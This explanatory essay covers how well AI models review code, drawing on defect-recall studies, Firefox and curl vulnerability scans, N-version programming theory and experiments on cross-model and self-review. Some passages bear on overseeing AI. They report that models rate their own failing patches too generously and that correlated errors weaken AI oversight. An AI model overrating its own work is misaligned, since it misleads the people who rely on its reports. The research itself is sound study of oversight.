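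The study tested nine systems on 174 pull requests from 11 open-source Python projects. Eight were made by running each of four models in two ways. The model either wrote one review of the diff, or drafted a review and then checked the diff again for what it had missed. The ninth was Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer.

The best systems found about a third of the defects (33.7% for GPT-5-mini and 33.0% for GPT-5.2, both with the second look). The two models found 49% and 46% of the defects rated high in severity. The second look raised recall for all four models, though not significantly for GPT-5.2.

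Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, yet 78% of its comments were useful. Judging a reviewer by how people respond to its comments, which is most of what OpenAI reports, can therefore hide how many defects it misses.

These projects had merged all 174 pull requests, so their human reviewers had let through every defect on the list. An AI reviewer that catches a third of such defects would be a valuable addition to human review. OpenAI's list has the opposite bias, since it consists of defects that an earlier AI reviewer had found. Neither list measures recall on all defects, and the true figure for a mixed set could be well above a third.

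Several details of the test also affect the number. The eight systems could not run code or search the repository, which OpenAI says limits a reviewer. The tracing may sometimes lead to a pull request that changed the faulty lines without causing the fault. The old issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen some in training, which could raise the number. Other models judged whether a comment matched the defect. Pereira and colleagues compared one of these with three developers, and it agreed with the majority on 72% of 60 comments, though the developers often disagreed among themselves.

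Other benchmarks use different lists of defects. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) compares AI reviews of 350 pull requests with the comments that human engineers made at the time, so it measures how closely a model's reviews match the engineers' and leaves out any defects they overlooked. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) follows reviews over several rounds of comments and revisions. The two existing review methods it tested had consistently low recall in this setting.

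Counting every defect equally can mislead too. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) gives a critical defect eight times the weight of a low-severity one. If a reviewer finds one critical defect and misses four low-severity ones, its recall is 20% with equal weights and 67% with the paper's weights.

### Old defects in Firefox

The strongest evidence in favor of AI reviewers comes from programs that people had already reviewed, tested and fuzzed for years. The models search the whole code base of such a program for *vulnerabilities*, defects that an attacker could exploit, instead of reviewing one change at a time.

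Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that its browser team's early experiments with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised too many false alarms to be practical. In early 2026 the team used Claude Opus 4.6 to scan nearly 6,000 files. According to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, the scan led to 112 reports, of which Mozilla confirmed 22 as security-sensitive.

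Mozilla then got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had at first released only to selected organizations. Mozilla used the model to find 271 security bugs that it fixed in Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them high-severity. The bugs Mozilla has published from its work with AI models include one that was 15 years old, one that was 20 years old, and one in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively. Counting bugs found by all methods, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

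Mozilla credits better models and a system that lets the model write and run a test case for each suspected bug. If the test case makes the browser crash or misuse memory, the report is very likely real, and otherwise the system can discard it. Like fuzzing, this works well for memory errors but would not expose an error such as a wrong late fee. Mozilla doesn't give the share of reports it rejected, but it fixed these bugs and shipped the fixes, which is strong evidence that they were real.

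### What curl's maintainers confirmed

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations, had complained for years about useless AI-generated reports, which people call "slop". Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, recounts that two of the six security reports curl received in one week of December 2025 were plainly slop. But AI tools had also found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. In *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026), he writes that "high quality chaos" had replaced the slop by about March 2026.

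Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reports the results of a scan with Mythos in May. Six months later, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg went through the first batch from a new Anthropic scanning service. The maintainers' verdicts on the claimed vulnerabilities were:

| Verdict | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug, or wrong | 3 | 4 |
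| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

The November scanner's precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real problem counts. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability, which lowers the first figure. The second figure is more relevant to judging AI review in general, and it is very good. However, one of the wrong reports was dangerous, because its recommended fix would have replaced correct code with a version containing the vulnerability it described.

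The May report also listed about twenty bugs that it did not claim were vulnerabilities, and barely any were false alarms. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos was much better than the AI tools curl had used before, which had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months. He called the excitement about the model "primarily marketing", but he considers AI tools in general significantly better than traditional analyzers at finding security flaws and mistakes.

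One reason is that these tools can use text as an oracle. According to Stenberg, they detect when a comment describes one behavior and the code does another, or when the code contradicts a network protocol's specification. A model could catch the defect in `late_fee` this way if a comment above the function said that customers have thirty full days. Stenberg hasn't seen an AI tool report a new kind of vulnerability, only new instances of familiar kinds.

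curl also uses AI tools to review pull requests, in addition to human review. Stenberg says that merges would be worse without them and that the project still merges bugs.

### Counting findings across many projects

Anthropic runs a similar search across hundreds of open-source projects. By November 2, 2026, it had collected 37,966 possible vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had fixed 629.

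The 94.2% may not hold for all the candidates, because the firms have checked only about a sixth of them and Anthropic gives priority to the most serious. The firms also work for Anthropic. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes findings that duplicate known bugs and those that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. A real bug may also be less serious than the model's rating suggests. An Anthropic update from May 2026 reports that reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They considered 90.6% real and agreed with the high or critical rating for 62.4%.

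Outsiders have been skeptical. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected in June that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a fix and that Anthropic was asking people to trust claims without details. VulnCheck, a security company, later doubted the true-positive rate because Anthropic's public ledger had more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. But a duplicate can be a real bug, and Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The low number of fixes doesn't show that the reports are false either, because someone has to check each report and write the fix, and volunteers do much of this work.

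A team with an excellent AI reviewer may still have too few people to act on what it finds. The curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July 2026 so they could rest. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, recalls that the reports had "sucked all the air out the room". At Mozilla, more than 100 people contributed code to the repairs.

None of these counts measures recall, because nobody knows how many defects remain in Firefox or curl. They also mostly concern code that people wrote, and kinds of error that a crash or a published protocol can expose. The repeated scans of curl give some idea of what a single scan misses. In May, after curl had been through years of fuzzing and months of work with other AI tools, Mythos found one vulnerability and about twenty bugs. In November, the maintainers accepted 41 more findings as real problems. Some of those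 may be in code merged since May, at around ten commits a day, but probably not all of them are. A short list from one scan is therefore weak evidence that few defects are left.

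## Do different models make the same mistakes?

A company can have an OpenAI or Google model review code that Claude wrote, but the review is much less useful if both models misread a phrase like "after 30 days" in the same way. Engineers had the same worry about people decades ago, when they paid several teams to each write the same program and hoped the teams would make different mistakes.

### Several programs and a vote

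In *N-version programming*, N teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other. The system runs all N programs on every input and uses the answer that most of them give. With three programs, the vote can fail only if at least two of them fail on the same input. If each program fails on a share $p$ of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance of that is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

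When $p$ is one in 1,000, this is about three in a million, so combining three fairly good programs would produce an excellent one.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe two systems that relied on this idea. Two programs controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish railway signals turned red if two programs disagreed. But N programs cost about N times as much as one, so few people outside safety-critical work took an interest. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again because language models have made them cheap.

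### Twenty-seven versions and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. An earlier experiment had already cleared up ambiguities in the specification. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the testing wouldn't remove the same defects from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

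Six of the students' 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on 0.07% of the million inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The shared defects appeared at both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. Other joint failures came from seemingly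 unrelated defects in different parts of the programs. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) set out to explain these failures in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*.

Voting still helped a great deal. The average group of three failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for the average single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on only about one in a million.

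### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result for years. They said the student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that the problem was too small to allow really different solutions. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams had used six programming languages, and the 82 defects removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

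In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that it matters whether programs fail on the same input, even if their defects differ, and that the UCLA team never tested for this. They also note that the programs in an earlier UCLA experiment failed on 27% of inputs, although those inputs may have been unusually hard. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to write diverse programs. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA group that included one of the critics later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

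The reply is persuasive on the main point. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the programs did not fail independently on their problem, not that voting is useless. Nobody had produced data in which failures were independent.

One objection to Knight and Leveson's results matters more for AI-written code than it did for aircraft. Critics argued that a vote gives a wrong result only when a majority of the programs make the same error, whereas Knight and Leveson also counted cases where a majority failed in different ways. An aircraft needs an answer at once, so it is a failure if no majority agrees. A billing program can hold the invoice until a clerk checks it, so only matching wrong answers would go undetected.

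More testing may not remove the shared defects. Knight and Leveson's reply cites a study of eight versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the defects that caused joint failures. They suggest that people who write test data probably make the same mistakes as people who write programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

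Aircraft makers drew different conclusions. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used diverse software on its A320, A330 and A340 families, but that Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have limited the conversations between software and system engineers that catch mistakes in the requirements. Boeing's argument is a good one for a mistake like the one in `late_fee`, because three isolated teams may all misread the contract, while one team that is free to ask the clerk could get it right.

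### Why separate work leads to joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input $x$. If two programmers are picked at random, both programs fail on that input with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

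$$\text{mean}(\theta^2) = \text{mean}(\theta)^2 + \text{variance}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if programs fail independently. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 20% of programmers fail on each of the hardest 10% of inputs, and nobody fails on the rest. The average failure rate is 2%, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.04% of inputs. In fact, both fail on an average of 4% of the hard inputs, which is 0.4% of all inputs, or ten times as many. This happens even if no programmer copies another, because when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

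Eckhardt and Lee worked through a hypothetical case, which they considered realistic, where the average program fails on one input in 5,000. If versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would be enough to push the failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs are harder than others, to the degree they assumed, it takes 17. On any input that more than half of all programmers would get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely. If most models answer that the fee is due on day 30, asking more of them only makes that wrong answer look more certain.

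*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the theory to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs hard. The variance is replaced by a *covariance*, which measures how much the two teams' chances of failure rise and fall together across inputs. It is positive if the teams struggle with the same inputs and negative if one team tends to do well where the other does badly. In principle, programs written with different methods could therefore fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

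### The same formula for a generator and a checker

The theory also applies when one model writes code and another checks it. Let $a(e)$ be the chance that the generator makes error $e$ when it has the opportunity, and $m(e)$ the chance that the checker misses that error. The error escapes with probability $a(e) \times m(e)$, so on average

$$\text{escapes} = \text{mean}(a) \times \text{mean}(m) + \text{covariance}(a, m)$$

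Multiplying the two averages, as the simple pipeline formula does, leaves out the last term.

Suppose that for 90% of the kinds of error, the generator rarely makes the error ($a = 0.01$) and the checker rarely misses it ($m = 0.1$). For the other 10%, the generator makes the error much more often ($a = 0.3$) and the checker usually misses it ($m = 0.8$). The averages are 0.039 and 0.17, so if their failures were independent, 0.66% of the opportunities for error would lead to an escaped defect, but the true figure is 2.5%.

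Now compare a second checker with the same average miss rate of 0.17. It misses only 20% of the errors that the generator often makes, but 16.7% of the others. For 1,000 opportunities, the expected numbers are:

| Kind of error | Opportunities | Errors made | Missed by first checker | Missed by second checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare for the generator | 900 | 9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Common for the generator | 100 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
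| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 24.9 | 7.5 |

If a company planted defects of every kind in equal numbers, both checkers would find 83% of them. But the first finds 36% of the generator's own errors, and the second finds 81%. Recall on planted defects can therefore be a poor guide to choosing a checker for a particular model's code.

Running the first checker again on the code it has approved would still leave about 19 errors, even if it were as likely to catch each kind of error as it was the first time. Running the second checker on that code instead would leave about five.

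*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies this calculation to real data from human checkers. Students looked for 16 planted defects in two simulated railway signalling programs. The final analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested the program. About 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one defect, while 28% of the testers and 78% of the readers missed another.

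On average, one reader missed 42.6% of the defects and one tester missed 48.3%. From these data, the researchers estimate what pairs of checkers would leave behind:

- two readers: 24.4%
- two testers: 30.6%
- one reader and one tester: 18.9%

If readers and testers missed defects independently, the expected figure for the mixed pair would be 20.6%, so reading and testing complemented each other slightly better than chance. All of that advantage came from one of the two programs, and 16 defects are too few to show that it would happen again. But the mixed pair beat both matched pairs on each program, even though testers were the weaker checkers on average. The result supports combining different kinds of check over repeating one. The benefit of pairing two AI models depends on whether they differ as much as a reader and a tester do, or only as much as two readers.

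### Twelve models on 224 problems

The most direct evidence comes from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026). The study had twelve models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. Some prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt, about 200,000 in all. Solutions written by people supplied the expected answers for the tests.

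The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They then compared pairs of the remaining programs that had at least one failure. If one program fails four of ten tests and another fails five, they would share an average of 4 × 5 / 10 = 2 failures by chance. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance.

On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, the share was about 72%, and the average excess over chance rose from 2.0 to 3.4 standard deviations. Some of that rise may be an effect of the measure, because the score can increase with the number of tests, and the study used about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score 3 with ten tests and about 4.4 with about 20.

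Programs from the same model failed together most often. The programming language mattered less, and the prompt made almost no difference, so asking a model for an unconventional solution is not a substitute for asking a different model.

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated votes. A single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time on average, and a vote of five raised this to 91%. If the programs' errors had been independent, the vote would have reached roughly 95%, so it achieved 44% of the improvement possible with independence. When all five programs came from one model, it achieved only 24%.

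Votes within one model nevertheless had a higher average success rate, 94%, because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests and so supplied more of the single-model groups. The best single model, GPT-OSS, also beat every mixture. It solved 98% alone and 97% in its best combination with another model. On this evidence, a team that wants correct programs should find the best model before considering a vote.

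The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems to find out why they failed. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying mistake. The task depended on how values were arranged on a grid, and the programs used only totals such as the grid's dimensions. In another, many programs counted step by step where a direct formula would do, and ran out of time on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with the time-out problem, and the strongest models wrote none of them.

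The study leaves out the largest models of its time, and contest problems differ greatly from ordinary business software. The researchers argue that contest problems should, if anything, make the models' errors more independent, because each problem has a precise specification and one correct behavior. That is plausible for a defect like the one in `late_fee`, since different models can misread a vague request in the same way. But the researchers also kept only problems of middling difficulty, where programs often fail on a few hard inputs, and time limits matter more in contests than in most billing programs. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models or kinds of software.

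Voting helped Knight and Leveson's students far more than it helped the models, but this does not establish that models are more alike than people. The students' programs failed on less than one input in 1,000, and Knight and Leveson measured failures per input, whereas Nogueira and colleagues count a program as wrong if it fails a single test. Nogueira and colleagues also did not run the same experiment on human programmers.

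### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

Two studies from 2025, neither mainly about code, suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a job-applicant screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, found the same trend after correcting for the agreement two accurate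 models would reach by chance.

Nogueira and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models. The failures of GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped least, and votes of five drawn from those two models achieved 69% of the possible improvement.

The findings may be compatible. Most of the "other models" in the coding study were weaker, and a strong model will share few failures with models that make simple mistakes it avoids. When Nogueira and colleagues combined two strong models, voting delivered only a moderate part of the possible improvement, which fits the 2025 results better. The measures also differ, because models that choose the same wrong option on a quiz have given the same answer, while programs that fail the same test may have produced different outputs.

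Leaderboards could also exaggerate the trend. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. As models improve, such questions make up a growing share of their remaining "errors", and the models agree on them because their answers are correct. This may not explain the whole effect, but it is a reason to prefer tests whose answers someone has checked.

Even if better models make more similar errors, they would not be worse checkers overall. Suppose two weak models each get 40% of cases wrong, independently. Both are wrong on 16% of cases. If two strong models each get 5% wrong and half of those errors coincide, both are wrong on 2.5%. The strong pair is much safer, but both models are wrong ten times as often as they would be if their errors were independent (0.25%). A company that relied on the 0.25% figure could badly underestimate how many defects reach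 its customers.

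## Can a checker catch errors the generator cannot see?

How far shared mistakes limit a second model depends partly on why the generator made the mistake. Suppose the company replaces its $5 fee with a percentage and asks an agent for this: "From day 31, charge 5% of the balance, rounded to the nearest dollar, with half dollars rounded up." The agent writes:

```python
def late_fee(days_unpaid, balance):
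    if days_unpaid >= 30:
        return round(balance / 20)
    return 0
```

This function has three defects, and the generator "cannot see" each of them in a different sense.

The comparison sign is wrong again, but this time the request is clear, and the model would identify `>=` as a mistake if someone pointed to it. This kind of error is an *oversight*, and a second review by the same model may be enough to find it.

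The second defect is the use of `round`. Python rounds a half to the nearest even number, so a $50 balance produces a fee of $2 instead of $3, although a $70 balance correctly produces $4. A model that treats `round` as always rounding halves up will write this line and approve it every time it reviews it. This is a *knowledge gap*, and a different model may not have it. A checker that runs the function on a $50 balance doesn't need the rule, because it can compare the result with the fee required by the request.

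The third defect isn't visible in the code. The company's contract gives charities 60 days to pay, but this term is in neither the request nor the repository. To catch the defect, a checker needs this *missing information* from the contract or from a person who knows it. The earlier request for a fee "after 30 days" similarly lacked information.

### The arguments for and against

A checker may catch errors the generator cannot see because, as mentioned at the outset, a single failing input is enough to show that a program is wrong. The checker can also run the code instead of relying only on reading it. If it hasn't seen the conversation in which the generator wrote the code, it starts without the generator's assumptions. It may also have information the generator lacked. If all of this holds, the checker should catch many of the generator's errors even if it is no more capable.

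UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of teaching slides, applies this reasoning to a program that stores data for several customer organizations. The program looks up stored entries by user number alone, so two organizations that both have a user 7 can see each other's data. The slides recommend giving a different model a record of the change and read-only access to the code, but not the first model's explanation, which could steer the second model toward the same diagnosis. The advice is sensible, but the slides include no measurements to support it.

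A checker may miss the generator's errors because the two have usually learned from much the same text, and so may share knowledge gaps and misread a request in the same way. Often nobody has written down exactly what the program is meant to do, so even a checker that can run the code lacks a test oracle for judging whether the output is correct.

The optimistic and pessimistic arguments mostly concern different errors. The optimistic argument is strongest for oversights, and the pessimistic one for missing information. The dispute is mainly about knowledge gaps and how often the optimistic argument's premises hold in practice.

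### Finding a failing input

A checker needs only one failing input to show that code is wrong, but it has to find that input. Only one balance in 40 triggers the rounding defect in `late_fee` if balances are in whole dollars, and only one in 4,000 does if they include cents.

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) asked models for inputs that break incorrect programs from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The models often failed, even when they were also given a correct solution. That solution could supply the right output for any input, so the hard part was finding an input that the incorrect program gets wrong. Newer models probably do better, but the result shows that counterexamples can be hard to find, even though one is enough to prove a program incorrect.

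Running the code also has limits. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) points out that a model without ready-made tests has to write its own, and these may not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. CodeT, a method that looks for patterns of agreement between candidate programs and generated tests, helped smaller models on simple Python problems but didn't remove this limit. Konstantinou and colleagues also found that models tend to write worse tests when given the defective code.

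In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025), test suites built mainly from model-generated material missed far more faults in human-written programs than in model-written ones. The models' errors were also more alike than people's. The lower miss rate on model-written faults may overstate how well these suites check AI-written code, because a fault that escapes the tests isn't counted as a miss if nobody else finds it.

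### The same conversation, a new session or another model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared different reviewers of the same work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean (ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts) and then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. The reviewers were Claude, either in the original conversation or in a new session, and three models from other companies. Song ran each of the ten review conditions three times on every text, for a total of 900 reviews, and used a program to match the findings to the planted errors.

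| Reviewer | Given the original request? | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same conversation | Yes | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, same conversation, second review | Yes | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, new session | Yes | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude, new session | No | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | No | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 24.9% | 30.6% |
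| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | 23.9% | 34.2% |

Song's main test scored each condition on a combination of recall and precision, and compared it with Claude in a new session without the request. Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly, and it was worse. GPT-5.4's lead was not significant.

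When both models had the request, GPT-5.4 found 40.0% of the planted errors in the ten code samples, only slightly more than the 36.7% that Claude found in a new session. But Claude raised fewer false alarms, with 46.9% precision compared with 35.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of GPT-5.4's overall advantage came from the tutorials. The code contained only 50 planted errors, so none of these differences is reliable.

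The two models found partly different errors. In one round without the request, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. Together they found 85, or 56.7%. If they had found errors independently, they would have shared about 24 and found about 96 together, so they missed the same errors more often than chance predicts. Two Claude sessions together found only 64, so pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 was clearly better than running Claude twice.

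This doesn't establish that the difference between the models helped. On the 29 texts where both GPT-5.4 reviews had worked, they found 76 of 145 errors, compared with 82 for the mixed pair, and that gap was not significant. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%. These comparisons match the number of reviews but not the amount of text processed, which Song recorded only for the Gemini models.

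The 56.7% also comes from one of the best rounds. Across all rounds, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%, and pairs of Claude sessions between 30.0% and 42.7%. The matching program could credit a comment on the right line even if the comment was about something else, and it counted a report of a real but unplanted error as a false alarm. It also compared the findings with a Korean answer key, and may have missed some of Claude's matches because most of Claude's reviews in the best round were in English.

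A more basic limit of Song's design is that Claude planted these errors on purpose, so they are not the errors it makes without noticing. As the covariance formula shows, a checker's recall on planted defects can differ greatly from its recall on a generator's own errors.

A different model can also raise false alarms because of its own knowledge gaps. Using keywords, Song attributed about 9% of the other models' false alarms to such gaps. Most of these were comments that a feature or tool mentioned in Claude's text did not exist. An engineer who accepts such a comment will remove something that works.

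Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) used the same Claude reviews and reported that reviews in a new session were better than reviews in the original conversation. A corrected version withdraws most of that claim. Song excluded one run of same-conversation reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, and Song could not confirm that they came from the model. Without that run, a review in a new session is not significantly better than a first review in the original conversation. It is still better than a second review there, so a user who wants another review is better off asking for it in a new session.

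### Why a model overrates its own patches

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect of conversational context. They had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate how likely each patch was to be correct. A model rated its patch in the same response that contained it, in answer to a follow-up question, or in a new context where the patch appeared in a user's message. They then checked the patches against the benchmark's tests.

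The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen passing patch got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. It did so 99% of the time when the rating was given in a new context, 92% in a follow-up, and 89% in the same response.

Most of the loss came from failing patches, which the model rated too generously when it had just written them. When another model rated the same patches, placing them earlier in the conversation had no such effect. Telling a model that it had written a patch made little difference. The bias seems to arise when a model continues from its own work, so a team can avoid much of it by copying the patch into a new session.

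This may explain why Song found so little difference between reviews done in the original conversation and reviews done in a new one. Song's reviewers were looking for errors that someone had inserted afterward, whereas Khullar and colleagues found the strongest bias when a model judged a patch it had just written. Song's sample was also so small that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

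The 99% is not a general measure of reviewer accuracy. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, and they counted a patch as correct if it passed the tests, although maintainers would reject many such patches. In Pereira and colleagues' study of older pull requests, the best reviewers found only about a third of the defects. The drop from 99% to 89% is better evidence about the effect of the conversation than either number is about review quality.

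### Evidence from one company's reviews

Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, examined 18 code reviews at one software team. Two to four models reviewed each piece of code, and the team confirmed 154 issues. No model found more than 64% of the issues in the code it reviewed, and 87 issues (56.5%) were each found by only one model. This agrees with Song's finding that different models notice different errors, but the evidence is weak.

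Claude helped draft the answer keys and was also one of the reviewers. The team only partly checked Claude's drafts against the source code. Some model had reported almost all the issues in the keys, so the keys mostly leave out errors that every model missed. No model reviewed the same code twice, so the study can't show whether a second session with the first model would have found as much as a second model did.

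Stone also reports that coverage rose from 33.6% with one company's models to 57.1% with two. The calculation counts an issue as missed even if the company's models never reviewed the code that contained it. Part of the gain from a second company therefore comes from reviewing more code.

A model can find errors in its own work that other models overlook. In some cases, Claude reviewed code it had written in an earlier session. It missed defects that other models caught, but it also found six that they missed, including those Stone considers the most serious.

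### Can models correct themselves?

According to Song, early research by Huang and colleagues in 2023 found that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying to do so sometimes made their answers worse. Tsui later tested 14 open models without built-in reasoning and found that they often failed to correct errors in their own output, even though they corrected the same errors when a user presented them. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5%.

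Coding agents now routinely get outside feedback from compilers and tests, and the early results did not rule out that such feedback helps. Many newer models also check their work while producing it. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) looked for phrases such as "let me check" in answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. The phrases appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

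Self-review without outside feedback can now help with code as well. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and submitted either the original draft or a corrected version. The table shows how many submitted programs passed the hidden tests, how many failing drafts the review fixed, and how many working drafts it broke.

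| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 96 (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 | 104 (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 98 (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures with no new information, which suggests that many were oversights. But the reviewer may sometimes have solved the problem again instead of finding the error. A second attempt without the draft might have passed some of the same tests, but the study didn't test this. At least one of Claude's fixes to GPT-5.5's drafts only removed formatting marks that had kept the grader from reading the program.

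Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it had already done more checking while writing, since it took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. If so, the early conclusion was too broad, but a separate self-review may still add little for a model that already checks its work carefully.

### Can a weaker checker oversee a stronger generator?

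A weaker model is usually cheaper to run as a checker, and the strongest available model has no stronger model to check it. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 was weaker than Claude. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, the number that passed fell from 106 to 96, a statistically significant drop.

GPT-5.5 and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten failures, though ten is too few for a real comparison. GPT-5.5 did harm by replacing working programs. In one case, it discarded a working method and rewrote the program around a different data structure, and the new version failed. The prompt contributed to this because the reviewer always had to submit a whole program.

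A weaker checker would do much less damage if it could only report errors and had to include a failing input with each report. A correct program has no failing inputs, so running the program on the proposed input would expose many false alarms, provided the right output is known. The program would behave the same way whether a strong or a weak model had suggested the input. This is the best reason to think weaker checkers can be useful, but they may still miss most errors.

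The other measurements are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least capable reviewer in Song's study, found fewer of the planted errors than Claude did in a new session with the same information. In Pereira and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini found as many defects in human-written code as GPT-5.2 did, but a strong model's errors may be harder to find.

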